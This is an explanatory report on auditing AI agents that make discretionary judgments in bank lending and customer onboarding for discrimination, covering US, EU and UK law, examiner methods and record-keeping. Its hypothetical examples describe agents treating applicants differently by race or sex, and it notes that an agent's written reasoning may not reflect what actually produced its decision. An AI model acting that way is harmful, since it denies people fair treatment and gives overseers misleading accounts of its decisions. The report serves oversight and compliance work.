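# Auditing AI agents' discretionary judgments in lending and customer onboarding for discrimination

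## What judgment calls AI agents make, and how examiners review such calls

Banks and other lenders have begun to use AI agents for parts of their lending and account-opening work. These agents are built on a language model and take several steps to carry out a task, such as reading documents, querying data, and recommending or making a decision. US law forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics, and bank examiners have established methods for checking whether human loan officers discriminate. Auditors can start from those methods when they check AI agents, though some of the methods need changing.

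A discretionary judgment, as the term is used here, is a choice that written policy leaves open, so that more than one answer would comply with it. For example, a loan applicant might earn $6,000 a month and have debt payments that, with the new loan included, would come to $2,670, or 44.5% of income. The bank's written policy sets the limit at 43% but allows exceptions for applicants with offsetting strengths. This applicant has savings worth several months of payments and a second job, begun seven months ago, that brings in another $300 a month. The policy would let an agent approve the loan as an exception, refuse it, ask for pay slips from the second job, or refer the case to an underwriter, the employee who normally decides whether the bank should take on a loan.

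Policy permits any answer on such files, so checking each decision against policy would not reveal discrimination. The agent could tend to approve these files for men and refuse them for women, and every decision would still pass.

A credit score raises a different problem. It applies one fixed formula to a fixed list of inputs, so the same inputs always give the same number, and an analyst can test the formula itself. An agent takes in free text, such as a letter explaining the second job, and its answer can turn on the wording. US supervisors draw a similar line. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, while separate guidance covers conventional models. (The title is less dramatic than it sounds: "super intelligence" is the agency's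 new name for AI in general, following an executive order.)

### Where banks use agents

Public evidence on how widely AI agents are used in lending is patchy, and much of it covers AI of every kind. *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters story in The Daily Record, relies on three unnamed sources. It reports that by June 2026 examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks, in routine examinations, to map their use of AI in lending, sanctions screening and know-your-customer checks (identity and risk checks on customers). One source said that AI now comes up in every bank examination. The supervisors were gathering information and relying on existing rules. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had described a similar approach in 2025 and listed biased lending decisions among the risks of AI in finance.

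The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52% of the financial firms surveyed were piloting or using agentic AI, and 23% had gone beyond the pilot stage. The sample leans towards financial technology companies, which adopt agents faster; among traditional institutions, 45% were piloting or using them. Across the whole sample, 54% of firms were at least piloting AI of any kind in credit risk and underwriting, and 52% in know-your-customer and anti-money-laundering work, but these figures don't show how many used agents for those tasks. Agent use appears to be growing quickly. According to Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026), agents made up nearly one in three of the AI uses that banks reported in the first quarter of 2026, up from 15% a quarter earlier, though most were in product and service operations.

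The evidence from Europe is less specific. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reported in February 2026 that more than 85% of them use AI in some form. A few months earlier, it noted that its supervisors were seeing banks add AI to loan decisions alongside traditional models. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (The Star, 2025), another Reuters story, reported that British banks were piloting agents in late 2025. In it, Jessica Rusu, the Financial Conduct Authority's chief data officer, expected consumer-facing versions early in 2026. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relies on an adoption figure from 2024 while regulators carry out a new survey.

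TD, a Canadian bank with a large US business, uses an AI agent for mortgages. Crosman (2026), in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, described it as gathering missing documents and verifying data. Banking Exchange's *TD Launches Agentic AI to Improve Real Estate Secured Lending* gives more detail: the agent classifies the client's documents, extracts the key information, calculates income, checks figures against selected policy requirements, looks for discrepancies and writes a summary memo for the underwriter. TD says this takes under three minutes on average, down from 15 hours. First Internet Bank of Indiana uses agents for compliance reviews of applicants for government-backed small-business loans, and has cut eight to ten hours of work to less than one, according to the trade publication PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People*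 (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that have gone further and let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. Rules written for people may leave more to an agent's discretion than the people who wrote them realised.

The best-known example in onboarding, Goldman Sachs's client-vetting agents, is still at the planning stage. OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic’s AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*, which summarises a CNBC interview, reports that the bank's chief information officer described the agents as in the early stages and expected them to launch soon. Much know-your-customer work is rules-based, as American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* describes it, but some of it requires judgment. For example, a rule that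 an applicant's address must match across documents doesn't settle what to do when one document shows last year's address. The agent can accept the explanation for the mismatch, ask for another document or escalate the case, and such questions may well arise more often for some groups of customers than for others.

### Deciding, recommending and preparing

TD's agent prepares a file and leaves the decision to an underwriter. Other agents recommend an outcome, and some decide. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked 143 AI vendors for the most autonomous mode that their products allow. For 21% of vendors, the AI only recommends; for 29%, it acts with a person's approval; for 26%, it acts and a person can step in; and for 24%, it can run with no person involved. Banks don't necessarily turn on these modes, which cover fraud alerts as well as loans. Still, a human may not make every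 choice that matters.

The OCC suggests grading the risk of a system by its potential consequences, by how much agency the bank transfers to it and by how closely people oversee it, with technical sophistication counting for less. On that view a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. (The framework guides examiners and sets no new expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).)

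That seems right for most of a bank's risks, but it could mislead on discrimination if a bank took it to mean that agents that only prepare files need little attention. In the opening file, an agent that writes the memo has to state the applicant's income. If it counts the second job, the ratio falls to 42.4%, under the limit, and the underwriter sees an ordinary approval. If it leaves the second job out, the underwriter sees a breach of policy. If the agent counted second jobs more readily for some groups than for others, the person who signs the decision would probably never notice, because the agent made that choice before writing the memo.

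### What examiners look for

Examiners who review people's lending decisions use the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, which the federal regulators of banks, savings institutions and credit unions (the OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve Board, OTS and NCUA) wrote together. The procedures distinguish two broad kinds of discrimination.

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, which examiners call a "prohibited basis." Examiners compare people who share the characteristic (the protected group) with other applicants (the control group). Sometimes a lender discriminates openly. In one example from the agencies, a lender offered credit cards with a $750 limit to applicants aged 21 to 30 and a $1,500 limit to applicants over 30. This violated the age rule in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US statute against discrimination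 in credit.

More often, the evidence comes from comparing how a lender treated similar applicants. In the agencies' example, a non-minority couple applies for a car loan, and the lender finds a court judgment against them in their credit report. The lender discusses it with them, learns that the judgment has since been vacated, and grants the loan. A minority couple applies for a similar loan, and the lender also finds adverse information in their report but refuses them without discussing it. A finding of discrimination does not require a hostile motive. If a lender appears to have treated similar applicants differently on a prohibited basis, it has to explain the difference, and an agency that doesn't find the explanation credible may conclude that the lender discriminated.

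Disparate impact occurs when a lender applies a neutral policy to everyone but the policy disproportionately burdens a protected group. The agencies give the example of a lender that makes no home loans below $60,000, which excludes more minority applicants because of their incomes or the house prices where they live. The disparity alone does not prove a violation. The lender can defend the policy as a business necessity if its reasons are real rather than speculative, but the defence can still fail if another policy would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect. The next section discusses the current dispute over how far US law still covers disparate impact.

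In the example of the two couples, the lender gave the first couple a chance to explain but not the second, though it applied its credit standards correctly to the second, at least on paper. The example matters for AI agents because banks are now giving them decisions like this, such as whom to ask for another document.

### Why discretion counts as a risk

The agencies expect disparate treatment to be more likely among marginal applicants, who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. Lenders have more discretion in these cases, and the outcome depends more on whether the loan officer suggests a way around a credit problem, spots a strength that offsets a weakness, or encourages the applicant to continue. Lenders don't have to give such help, but if they do, they must give it without discriminating.

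Examiners treat loose discretion as a warning sign before they open any loan files. Their list of risk factors includes vague or unduly subjective lending criteria, a lack of clear guidance on exceptions, files that don't record why someone made an exception, and a high rate of exceptions or of overrides of credit-score cutoffs. In pricing, they look for officers who can depart from the rate sheet without clear and objective criteria, especially where officers earn more by charging more. They also look for unclear standards on referring applicants to another product or lending channel. Where past examinations have found no problems and staff have no discretion over price or terms, examiners may spend their time elsewhere. None of these risk factors proves discrimination, but examiners can use them to identify where it could happen without leaving an obvious trace.

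Examiners first learn how the lender's credit operations work and who has authority to make which decisions. They use the risk factors to choose a focus, meaning a product, market, decision centre, period, protected group and control group. They then review the lender's own compliance system, which helps them decide how many files to read. Next they verify that the data are accurate, document any overt evidence of discrimination and compare how the lender treated similar applicants in approvals and, where relevant, in pricing, product placement and the areas it serves. They may also use statistical analysis at larger lenders. Finally, they ask the lender to explain any apparent differences in treatment, weigh its explanations and reach a conclusion.

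### What changes when the decision-maker is an agent

Most of this also applies to AI agents. Comparative evidence does not require a conscious intention to discriminate, so there is no need to settle whether a language model can have one. Marginal applicants are still the ones whose outcomes depend on judgment. Vague criteria are as much of a problem in a prompt (the bank's written instructions to its agent) as in a loan officer's manual. An agent earns no commission, but a prompt that stresses speed or loan volume could push its judgments in a similar direction.

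People also remain responsible for what agents do. Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, quotes the mortgage lawyer Peter Idziak, who advises treating an agent as a human employee and assuming the same liability for its actions. Finkelstein (2026), in *Wither AI*, writes that the federal licensing law for mortgage staff does not require AI loan officers to hold a licence, but that other laws and regulators still call for a responsible person.

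Reviewing an agent's decisions differs from reviewing a loan officer's mostly because the agent is software. It can decide the same file again with no memory of the first decision, which a loan officer can't do. An auditor can therefore change one detail, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the decision changes. This only works if the bank has kept the version of the agent that made the original decision, or can rebuild it.

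An agent can also leave a full log of the documents it opened, the data it queried and the messages it sent, where a loan officer might leave a two-line note. Such logs partly fix the missing paperwork that examiners complain about. They also give examiners more to request, and Idziak told Sexton that he would not be surprised to see a regulator ask for every call transcript and run its own AI over them. It is less clear how many lenders keep logs this detailed. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) reports advice that lenders should keep unalterable logs of every action their agents take, but the advice comes from a company that sells mortgage software. Even a full log may not explain a decision, because the reasons the agent wrote down may not be what produced its answer.

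An AI agent's judgments can change overnight, when a vendor replaces the underlying model or someone at the bank edits the prompt, whereas loan officers turn over gradually and change their habits slowly. When one lender has bought another, the agencies already tell examiners not to compare applications that the two judged under different standards. Auditors should be just as careful about pooling files from before and after a model change. Examiners may also give less scrutiny to a lending operation with a clean record, provided that its staff and underwriting have not changed significantly. A new model ought to count as a significant change, since it amounts to replacing the whole lending staff at once.

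Finally, one model may decide thousands of cases. Suppose 20 loan officers share a bank's marginal applicants equally, and only one of them refuses applicants from a protected group more often than similar applicants from the control group, by ten percentage points. Across the bank the gap is half a point, and an examiner could easily miss it. If a single agent with the same bias replaces all 20 officers, the gap across the bank is ten points. That does far more harm, and the same bias may recur at any lender that uses the model in a similar way. The larger gap is also much easier to detect, because the same agent decides every case.

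## Which discrimination rules apply

The same gap between two groups can be unlawful for one kind of loan and lawful for another, so an auditor has to choose the legal standard before testing anything. In the earlier example of the applicant with a second job, suppose the agent counts jobs begun in the past year for men but not for women. That is disparate treatment, and every law below that covers sex forbids it. Now suppose the agent leaves out these jobs for everyone, but women rely on them more often than men do. Whether this neutral practice with an unequal effect can be unlawful depends on the type of loan, the state or country, and a US federal rule that changed in July 2026 and that two lawsuits are now challenging.

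### The 2026 change to Regulation B

ECOA covers all kinds of credit, including credit cards, car loans and business loans. It forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, and against people whose income comes from public assistance or who have used their rights under federal consumer credit law. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the statute, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", its term for disparate impact.

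The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B from the Federal Reserve in 2011, has now removed that test. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, concludes that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

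The CFPB's main argument concerns the wording of ECOA. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act (FHA) covers disparate impact. The Court relied heavily on a phrase that forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, since the phrase describes a result rather than a motive. ECOA forbids creditors to discriminate but has no such phrase. The CFPB argues that the Federal Reserve found support for disparate impact only in ECOA's legislative history, which can't make up for the missing words. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted that it does, with little analysis (the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds), and two more have assumed it without deciding.

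The CFPB also gave policy reasons. A lender that fears liability for unequal outcomes might weigh race or sex when it designs its policies, which is close to what ECOA forbids and, in the CFPB's view, raises constitutional problems. The lender might also drop a new product that would have helped many borrowers. The CFPB added that disparate-impact liability could burden the developers and users of AI models that might widen access to credit. But it treated these points as secondary because, on its reading, Congress had already decided whether ECOA allows such liability.

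Opponents read the same words as covering disparate impact. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the plaintiffs point out that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. The Supreme Court used that phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and Congress passed ECOA three years later. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments cited *Griggs* and stated that courts were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices. In 1995 and 1997, Congress rejected bills that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. Some commenters on the proposal also cited the punitive damages section, under which courts must consider how far a violation was intentional. That requirement would be odd if every violation were intentional, though the CFPB replies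 that it could refer to degrees of intent.

The plaintiffs worry that a model can reproduce past discrimination even if nobody intends it to. This risk seems at least as serious for AI agents as for credit scores, because an agent can develop a pattern of decisions that nobody at the bank chose or wrote down.

The opponents' best textual point may come from the FHA. Section 805, which covers mortgage lending, is worded much like ECOA and has no phrase about results, yet *Inclusive Communities* held that it covers disparate impact too. The CFPB answers that section 805 has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only disparate treatment. ECOA's exemptions instead permit things, such as certain questions about marital status, that would otherwise count as disparate treatment. The distinction is reasonable, but a court could easily find it too fine,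 especially since the Supreme Court explained its reading of section 805 only briefly.

Lawyers who advise lenders are unsure how courts will rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the conservative majority may well side with the agency.

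The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed their suit in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. Two of the four are consultancies that test lenders' decisions for discrimination, and they say they have already lost work because of the rule. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule, and both sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027. A second suit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The National Consumer Law Center, which announced that suit, represents the plaintiffs along with the Legal Defense Fund.

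If a court restores the effects test, it might apply it to loans refused in the meantime, since people generally have five years to sue under ECOA. A creditor that follows an official rule in good faith is not liable under ECOA for doing so, even if a court later strikes the rule down. This defence doesn't extend to the FHA or state law, so it is safer for many lenders to keep testing for disparate impact.

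### What ECOA still forbids

Under the CFPB's new official comment, a neutral criterion can violate ECOA only if it is used as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it to help or harm people because of that characteristic. A bank would violate this rule if it told its agent to refuse exceptions in certain neighbourhoods in order to lend to fewer Black applicants. The comment would probably not apply if the agent began treating income from a kind of work common in one group as less reliable and nobody wanted that result.

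A bank that finds out about the habit and leaves the agent as it is may still not intend to discriminate. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court distinguished between acting because of a harmful effect on a group and acting in spite of it. If courts apply the same distinction here, the bank's knowledge of an unequal effect would be evidence of intent but would not prove it.

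The criterion isn't neutral if the agent reacts to the protected characteristic itself, for example by becoming less willing to grant an exception when it reads a name common among Black Americans. A loan officer who did the same would be treating applicants differently by race, even without noticing. The examiners' procedures require no hostile motive, and an auditor who finds that an applicant's race or sex changes the agent's answer should treat it as disparate treatment. A bank could object that none of its staff intended this and that software can't intend anything, and the new comment does not settle whose intention counts when an agent makes the judgment.

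Regulation B has long distinguished statistically validated credit scoring systems from "judgmental" systems, which include all others. A scoring system may use age as a predictive factor, so long as it doesn't count old age against anyone. A judgmental system may consider age only to determine a pertinent element of creditworthiness. An agent that reads a file and weighs its contents is almost certainly a judgmental system, even if the file includes a credit score. The CFPB also kept its warning that disparate treatment could occur where a lender combines a credit score with individual discretion. It presumably had loan officers in mind, but an agent that decides on exceptions exercises the same kind of discretion.

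Agents that talk to customers must also follow the discouragement rule. A lender may not make statements that it knows or should know would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal, or worse terms, because of a protected characteristic. The CFPB's examples include telling a retired person not to bother applying and using interview scripts that discourage people on a prohibited basis. An agent's prompt can work like an interview script. The rule used to cover "acts or practices" and now covers only words and images. An agent's slow replies to some people who had not yet applied would probably fall outside the new rule, though ECOA's main prohibition protects people once they apply.

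The CFPB declined to answer two questions that matter to auditors. Some lenders asked it to confirm that they could keep estimating the demographic make-up of their applicant pool to check their own compliance. This practice is called proxy analysis, but it is unrelated to the forbidden proxies described above. The agency replied that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, and it neither endorsed nor banned the practice. Others wanted the rule to state that statistical gaps alone can't prove disparate treatment, but the CFPB left that question to the courts.

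### Where disparate impact still counts

The FHA covers loans to buy, build, repair or improve a home, and any loan secured on one. It therefore covers a small-business loan secured on the owner's house, but normally not an unsecured loan to the same business. The FHA adds disability and familial status (chiefly, having children under 18) to the characteristics ECOA protects, but leaves out age, marital status and income from public assistance. An auditor of mortgage decisions has to test under both statutes, and can't assume that a disparate-impact claim is available for every group ECOA protects.

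The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) also proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its regulation on disparate impact under the FHA. In a supplementary notice that August, HUD (2026) still referred to this as a proposal. Withdrawal would leave disparate-impact liability to the courts and remove the agency's account of how the parties prove such a case. It would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, because only the Supreme Court or Congress can do that. Federal agencies might bring fewer cases, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

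States can go further. In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers home lending, among other things. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on 3 September 2026 to overturn it (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). According to the suit, challengers can use census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants and need not show that a gap is statistically meaningful, while housing providers and home lenders must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The association argues that its members could protect themselves only by considering race, which federal law forbids. It also says that state officials apply the rule's provisions on automated decision tools to lending. These claims come from a party that wants the rule struck down, and no judge had ruled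 on the suit when Romero reported it.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company that used AI models. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. It also objected that Earnest automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card. The state further alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. A settlement sets no precedent, and the case concerned scoring models instead of agents. But the allegation about training applies readily to an agent that a bank tunes on its underwriters' past exceptions, since the agent could learn their biases along with their skill.

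More cases may follow. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 promising to keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields. Colorado tried a broader approach with a 2024 AI law that would have required firms using AI for important decisions, including loans, to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful differences in treatment or impact. Legislators then postponed its start from February to June 2026 to renegotiate it, so lenders there should check the terms now in force.

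### What bank supervisors check

Examiners' priorities have also changed, somewhat ahead of the regulation. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That July, the OCC told its examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact. A national bank could therefore pass an OCC examination and still face an FHA or state claim over the same mortgages. Examiners can still use the comparative methods described in the previous section because those are mostly tests for disparate treatment.

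In April 2026 regulators issued new guidance on model risk, the risk of a bank relying on a model that is wrong or misused (OCC Bulletin 2026-13 and Federal Reserve SR 26-2). The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. If a bank uses a credit score and then lets an agent decide on exceptions, the guidance would cover the score but not the agent.

The OCC's framework for examiners, published on 4 November 2026, partly fills the gap for the banks that the OCC supervises. It has sixteen components, including testing, documentation, vendor risk and compliance, and its list of bank activities begins with credit decisions. The OCC tells examiners to ask how AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as credit and compliance risk, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk. This is sensible for discrimination, because an unlawful refusal is equally unlawful whether a person or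 an agent makes it. But the framework relies heavily on examiners' judgment, and the OCC describes its considerations as illustrative, so two examiners could reasonably ask for quite different evidence about the same agent. The OCC expects to revise the framework regularly.

ECOA also requires the agencies to refer a case to the Department of Justice when they believe a lender has a pattern or practice of discouraging or refusing applicants in violation of the statute. A biased AI agent that handles every marginal file is more likely to produce such a pattern than one biased loan officer.

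### Opening an account

Identity and risk checks on a new customer usually involve no credit, so ECOA doesn't normally cover them. ECOA does apply if the agent also decides whether to offer the customer an overdraft line or a credit card. US federal law provides little protection against discrimination in the rest of the onboarding process.

The main statute is 42 U.S.C. 1981, which originated in 1866 and gives everyone the same right as white citizens to make and enforce contracts. It covers race, which the Supreme Court reads to include ancestry and ethnic characteristics, but not sex, age or religion as such. It forbids only intentional discrimination. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Court added that plaintiffs must show they would not have suffered the loss but for their race.

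The previous section described a customer whose documents show two different addresses. If the agent refuses customers with Arabic names over such a mismatch but accepts the explanation from others, a refused customer might have a claim under section 1981. Rerunning the file under another name would help answer the "but for" question. If the agent asks only customers with Arabic names for another document, then opens the account, a claim would be harder because they got the contract. If it asks everyone with a mismatch for the same document, a group that is asked more often because it moves house more often has no claim under section 1981 on that basis.

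In 2022 the CFPB tried to fill this gap by treating discrimination in any consumer financial service as an unfair practice, but a federal court in Texas set that policy aside the following year. State law may help. Some states' public accommodations laws, which govern businesses that serve the public, could cover bank accounts, and New Jersey's new rule applies to public accommodations and contracting as well as to home loans. An auditor would need to check in each state whether the law covers banks and disparate impact.

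The August 2025 executive order on fair banking directs federal regulators to find and act against banks that have refused or restricted services because of customers' political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities. The order does not itself give customers a right to sue. But a bank that expects questions from its regulator has good reason to check whether its onboarding agent treats, for example, a religious charity or a gun shop differently, even though ECOA's list of prohibited grounds includes neither politics nor line of business.

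### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law forbids both direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU directives apply both prohibitions to race, ethnic origin and sex in services offered to the public, including loans and bank accounts. For age, religion and disability, protection in financial services depends more on national law, but two EU laws add to it. The rules on payment accounts forbid banks to discriminate on any ground listed in the Charter of Fundamental Rights against consumers legally resident in the Union who apply for an account. A new consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, similarly protects people seeking loans.

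The EU's AI Act adds duties for firms that build or use AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for possible bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight, and lenders that use them must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so lenders should check which date now applies.

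The Act exempts AI that performs a merely preparatory task, which might include an agent that only prepares a loan file. But the exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which means processing their data automatically to evaluate such things as their economic situation. An agent that calculates an applicant's income and flags discrepancies could well be doing that. Systems that assess companies or detect fraud fall outside this high-risk category. An agent for ordinary account opening usually would too, unless it does something else on the Act's list, such as certain kinds of biometric identification.

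In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 applies to loans and accounts because both are services to the public. (Northern Ireland has its own equality laws.) The Act forbids direct discrimination, such as an agent treating someone worse because of race, even if nobody at the bank meant any harm. It also forbids indirect discrimination unless the bank can show that its practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. As a partial exception, financial firms may treat customers differently by age, but where they assess risk they must rely on relevant information from a source that it is reasonable to trust. A language model's generalisations about older borrowers would probably not qualify. Banks must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, so an agent that treats everyone the same could break the law.

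The table gives the main test for each kind of decision, as the law stood in early December 2026.

| Decision | Jurisdiction | Test that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, or other loan secured on a home | US, federal | Disparate treatment under ECOA and the FHA; disparate impact under the FHA only |
| Credit card, car loan, student loan or unsecured business loan | US, federal | Disparate treatment under ECOA, including intentional proxies; no disparate impact while the 2026 rule stands |
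| Any loan | US, states | Varies; some states also apply disparate impact, as New Jersey does to home loans |
| Opening an account without credit | US, federal | Intentional race discrimination under section 1981; regulators also look for refusals based on politics, religion or lawful business |
| Opening an account without credit | US, states | Varies with each state's law on businesses that serve the public |
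| Consumer loan | EU | Direct and indirect discrimination, with some grounds depending on national law; AI Act duties once they apply |
| Opening a payment account | EU | Direct and indirect discrimination by race or sex; wider protection for consumers under the payment-account rules |
| Loan or account | Great Britain | Direct and indirect discrimination under the Equality Act, with an exception for age; reasonable adjustments for disability |

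## Setting up the audit: decision points, records and group data

An audit can fail before anyone compares applicants, either because the bank kept only its final decisions when the unequal treatment happened earlier in the process, or because the auditor can't tell which applicants belong to which group. A bank can fix both problems fairly cheaply before it deploys an agent, but often can't fix them two years later.

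### Listing the agent's judgments

Suppose 100 men and 100 women submit similar borderline loan applications. The agent asks 20 of the men and 60 of the women for extra documents, and a quarter of those asked in each group give up. The agent then approves everyone who remains, 95 men and 85 women. Comparing refusal rates shows no difference because the agent refused nobody, but three times as many women as men went without a loan. The women who got loans were also more likely than the men to have been delayed by the document request.

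ECOA covers every aspect of a credit transaction, so the unequal requests could be unlawful even where the agent approved the woman's loan. The OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve Board, OTS and NCUA treat two related patterns as risk factors: large differences between groups in processing times, and a much higher share of withdrawn or incomplete applications from a protected group.

To find the decision points, the auditor can follow a file from first contact to final outcome, and read the policy and prompt for wording that leaves the agent a choice, such as "may", "if appropriate" or "satisfactory explanation". Reading a few dozen complete logs also helps, because agents make choices that nobody wrote into a policy. For example, an agent might look up only some applicants' employers online.

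For each point, the auditor notes the agent's options and which applicants could have received each one. The second step is easy to forget because a file may not show what an applicant wasn't offered. In the earlier example of the two couples, the minority couple's file would have no record of the missing conversation. With an agent's logs, an auditor can pull every file in which the agent found adverse information and count how often it asked for an explanation.

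| Decision point | What the agent chooses | Files to compare |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit** | | |
| Help | Whether to explain a problem or suggest a way round it | Files with a problem the applicant could fix |
| Documents | Whether to ask for more evidence, and how much | Files with the same gap or discrepancy |
| Income | Which earnings to count | Files with similar second jobs or irregular pay |
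| Exceptions | Whether to propose or grant one | Files that miss a limit by a similar amount |
| Referral | Whether to send the file to an underwriter, another product or another channel | Files that qualify for the same options |
| Pricing | Whether to waive a fee or depart from the rate sheet | Loans with the same listed price |
| Refusal | Whether to refuse, make a smaller offer or wait for more information | Files with the same weakness |
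| **Onboarding** | | |
| Identity mismatch | Whether to accept an explanation, ask for proof or escalate | Customers with the same kind of mismatch |
| Source of funds | Whether to ask where money came from, and what proof is enough | Customers with similar deposits and occupations |
| Risk rating | Which rating to give where policy leaves room | Customers with the same listed risk factors |
| Delay | Whether to hold the application, and for how long | Customers with the same checks outstanding |
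| Refusal | Whether to turn the customer away | Customers with the same unresolved concern |

Some of these judgments affect later ones. If an onboarding agent gives one group higher risk ratings, that group will face more questions and longer waits. An auditor who then compares only customers with the same rating could find that the agent treats them all alike, and miss the bias in the rating. At each decision point, the auditor should compare customers on facts that predate the agent's judgments, such as the customers' documents, rather than on the agent's earlier conclusions.

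### Recording each judgment

The auditor needs to be able to rebuild what the agent had in front of it when it made each choice. For that, the bank should save:

- the file exactly as the agent received it, including any text that software extracted from scanned pages
- the documents the agent retrieved, including the passages of policy it read
- each tool call (a query or command that the agent sends to another system) and the result
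- the full prompt, including any part that a vendor wrote
- the exact model version and its settings, such as the one that controls how much its answers vary
- every output, including memos and messages to the applicant
- any change a person made afterwards, with the person's name, the time and the reason

The record of each decision needs to include the policy passages the agent read, as well as a copy of the full manual, because many agents search the manual and read only the passages that the search returns. An agent may therefore read different passages for two applicants with similar files. The record also needs the results of tool calls, because a credit report fetched today won't match the one the agent saw last March. The bank needs to save the agent's original output along with any version an underwriter corrected, or nobody can tell the agent's bias from the underwriter's. The agent's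 written reasoning belongs in the record too.

US law requires some of this. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, part of Regulation B, a lender must keep the application and any other recorded information it used to evaluate the application. The usual period is 25 months after the lender tells the applicant its decision, or that the application is incomplete. For withdrawn applications, the period generally runs from the date of application, so the records should still include the people who gave up in the example above. The period for business credit is 12 months, or 60 days if the business has revenue above $1 million, unless the applicant asks in writing for the reasons for the decision or for the lender to keep the records. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep everything until the matter ends.

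The documents an agent retrieved and the results of its tool calls almost certainly count as information used in evaluating the application. It is less clear whether the prompt and the model version do, since they are arguably part of the method. An official comment lets lenders keep only the data they entered into a computer system if the system decides mechanically from those data alone, but an agent that reads letters and looks things up does not fit that description. Another comment lets a lender with a computerised system skip paper copies if it can regenerate the information. That works for a form letter, but an agent asked to write the same memo again may write a different one, so the lender should save the original.

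The legal minimum is also too short for some purposes. Applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so a bank that deletes its logs after 25 months may have to defend decisions it can no longer reconstruct. In onboarding, US anti-money-laundering rules require banks to keep identification records for customers, but people the bank turns away generally aren't customers under those rules. An auditor would want those people's files most, and the bank may need its own rule for keeping them.

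Supervisors have started to describe fuller records for AI but don't yet require them. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's framework for examiners includes prompts, outputs and logs among the data a bank may need to govern. *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking*, from the software vendor Diagrid, quotes similar language about logging prompts and tracking model versions from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms.

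### Which tests stay confidential

A bank might hesitate to look for discrimination if a regulator or plaintiff could then demand the results. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* addresses this by making the results of a qualifying self-test privileged, so government agencies and applicants can't obtain them or use them to prove a violation of ECOA. The test must be voluntary, be designed and used specifically to check the lender's compliance with ECOA, and create information that the lender could not get from its loan files. The standard example is sending in fictitious applicants, sometimes in matched pairs.

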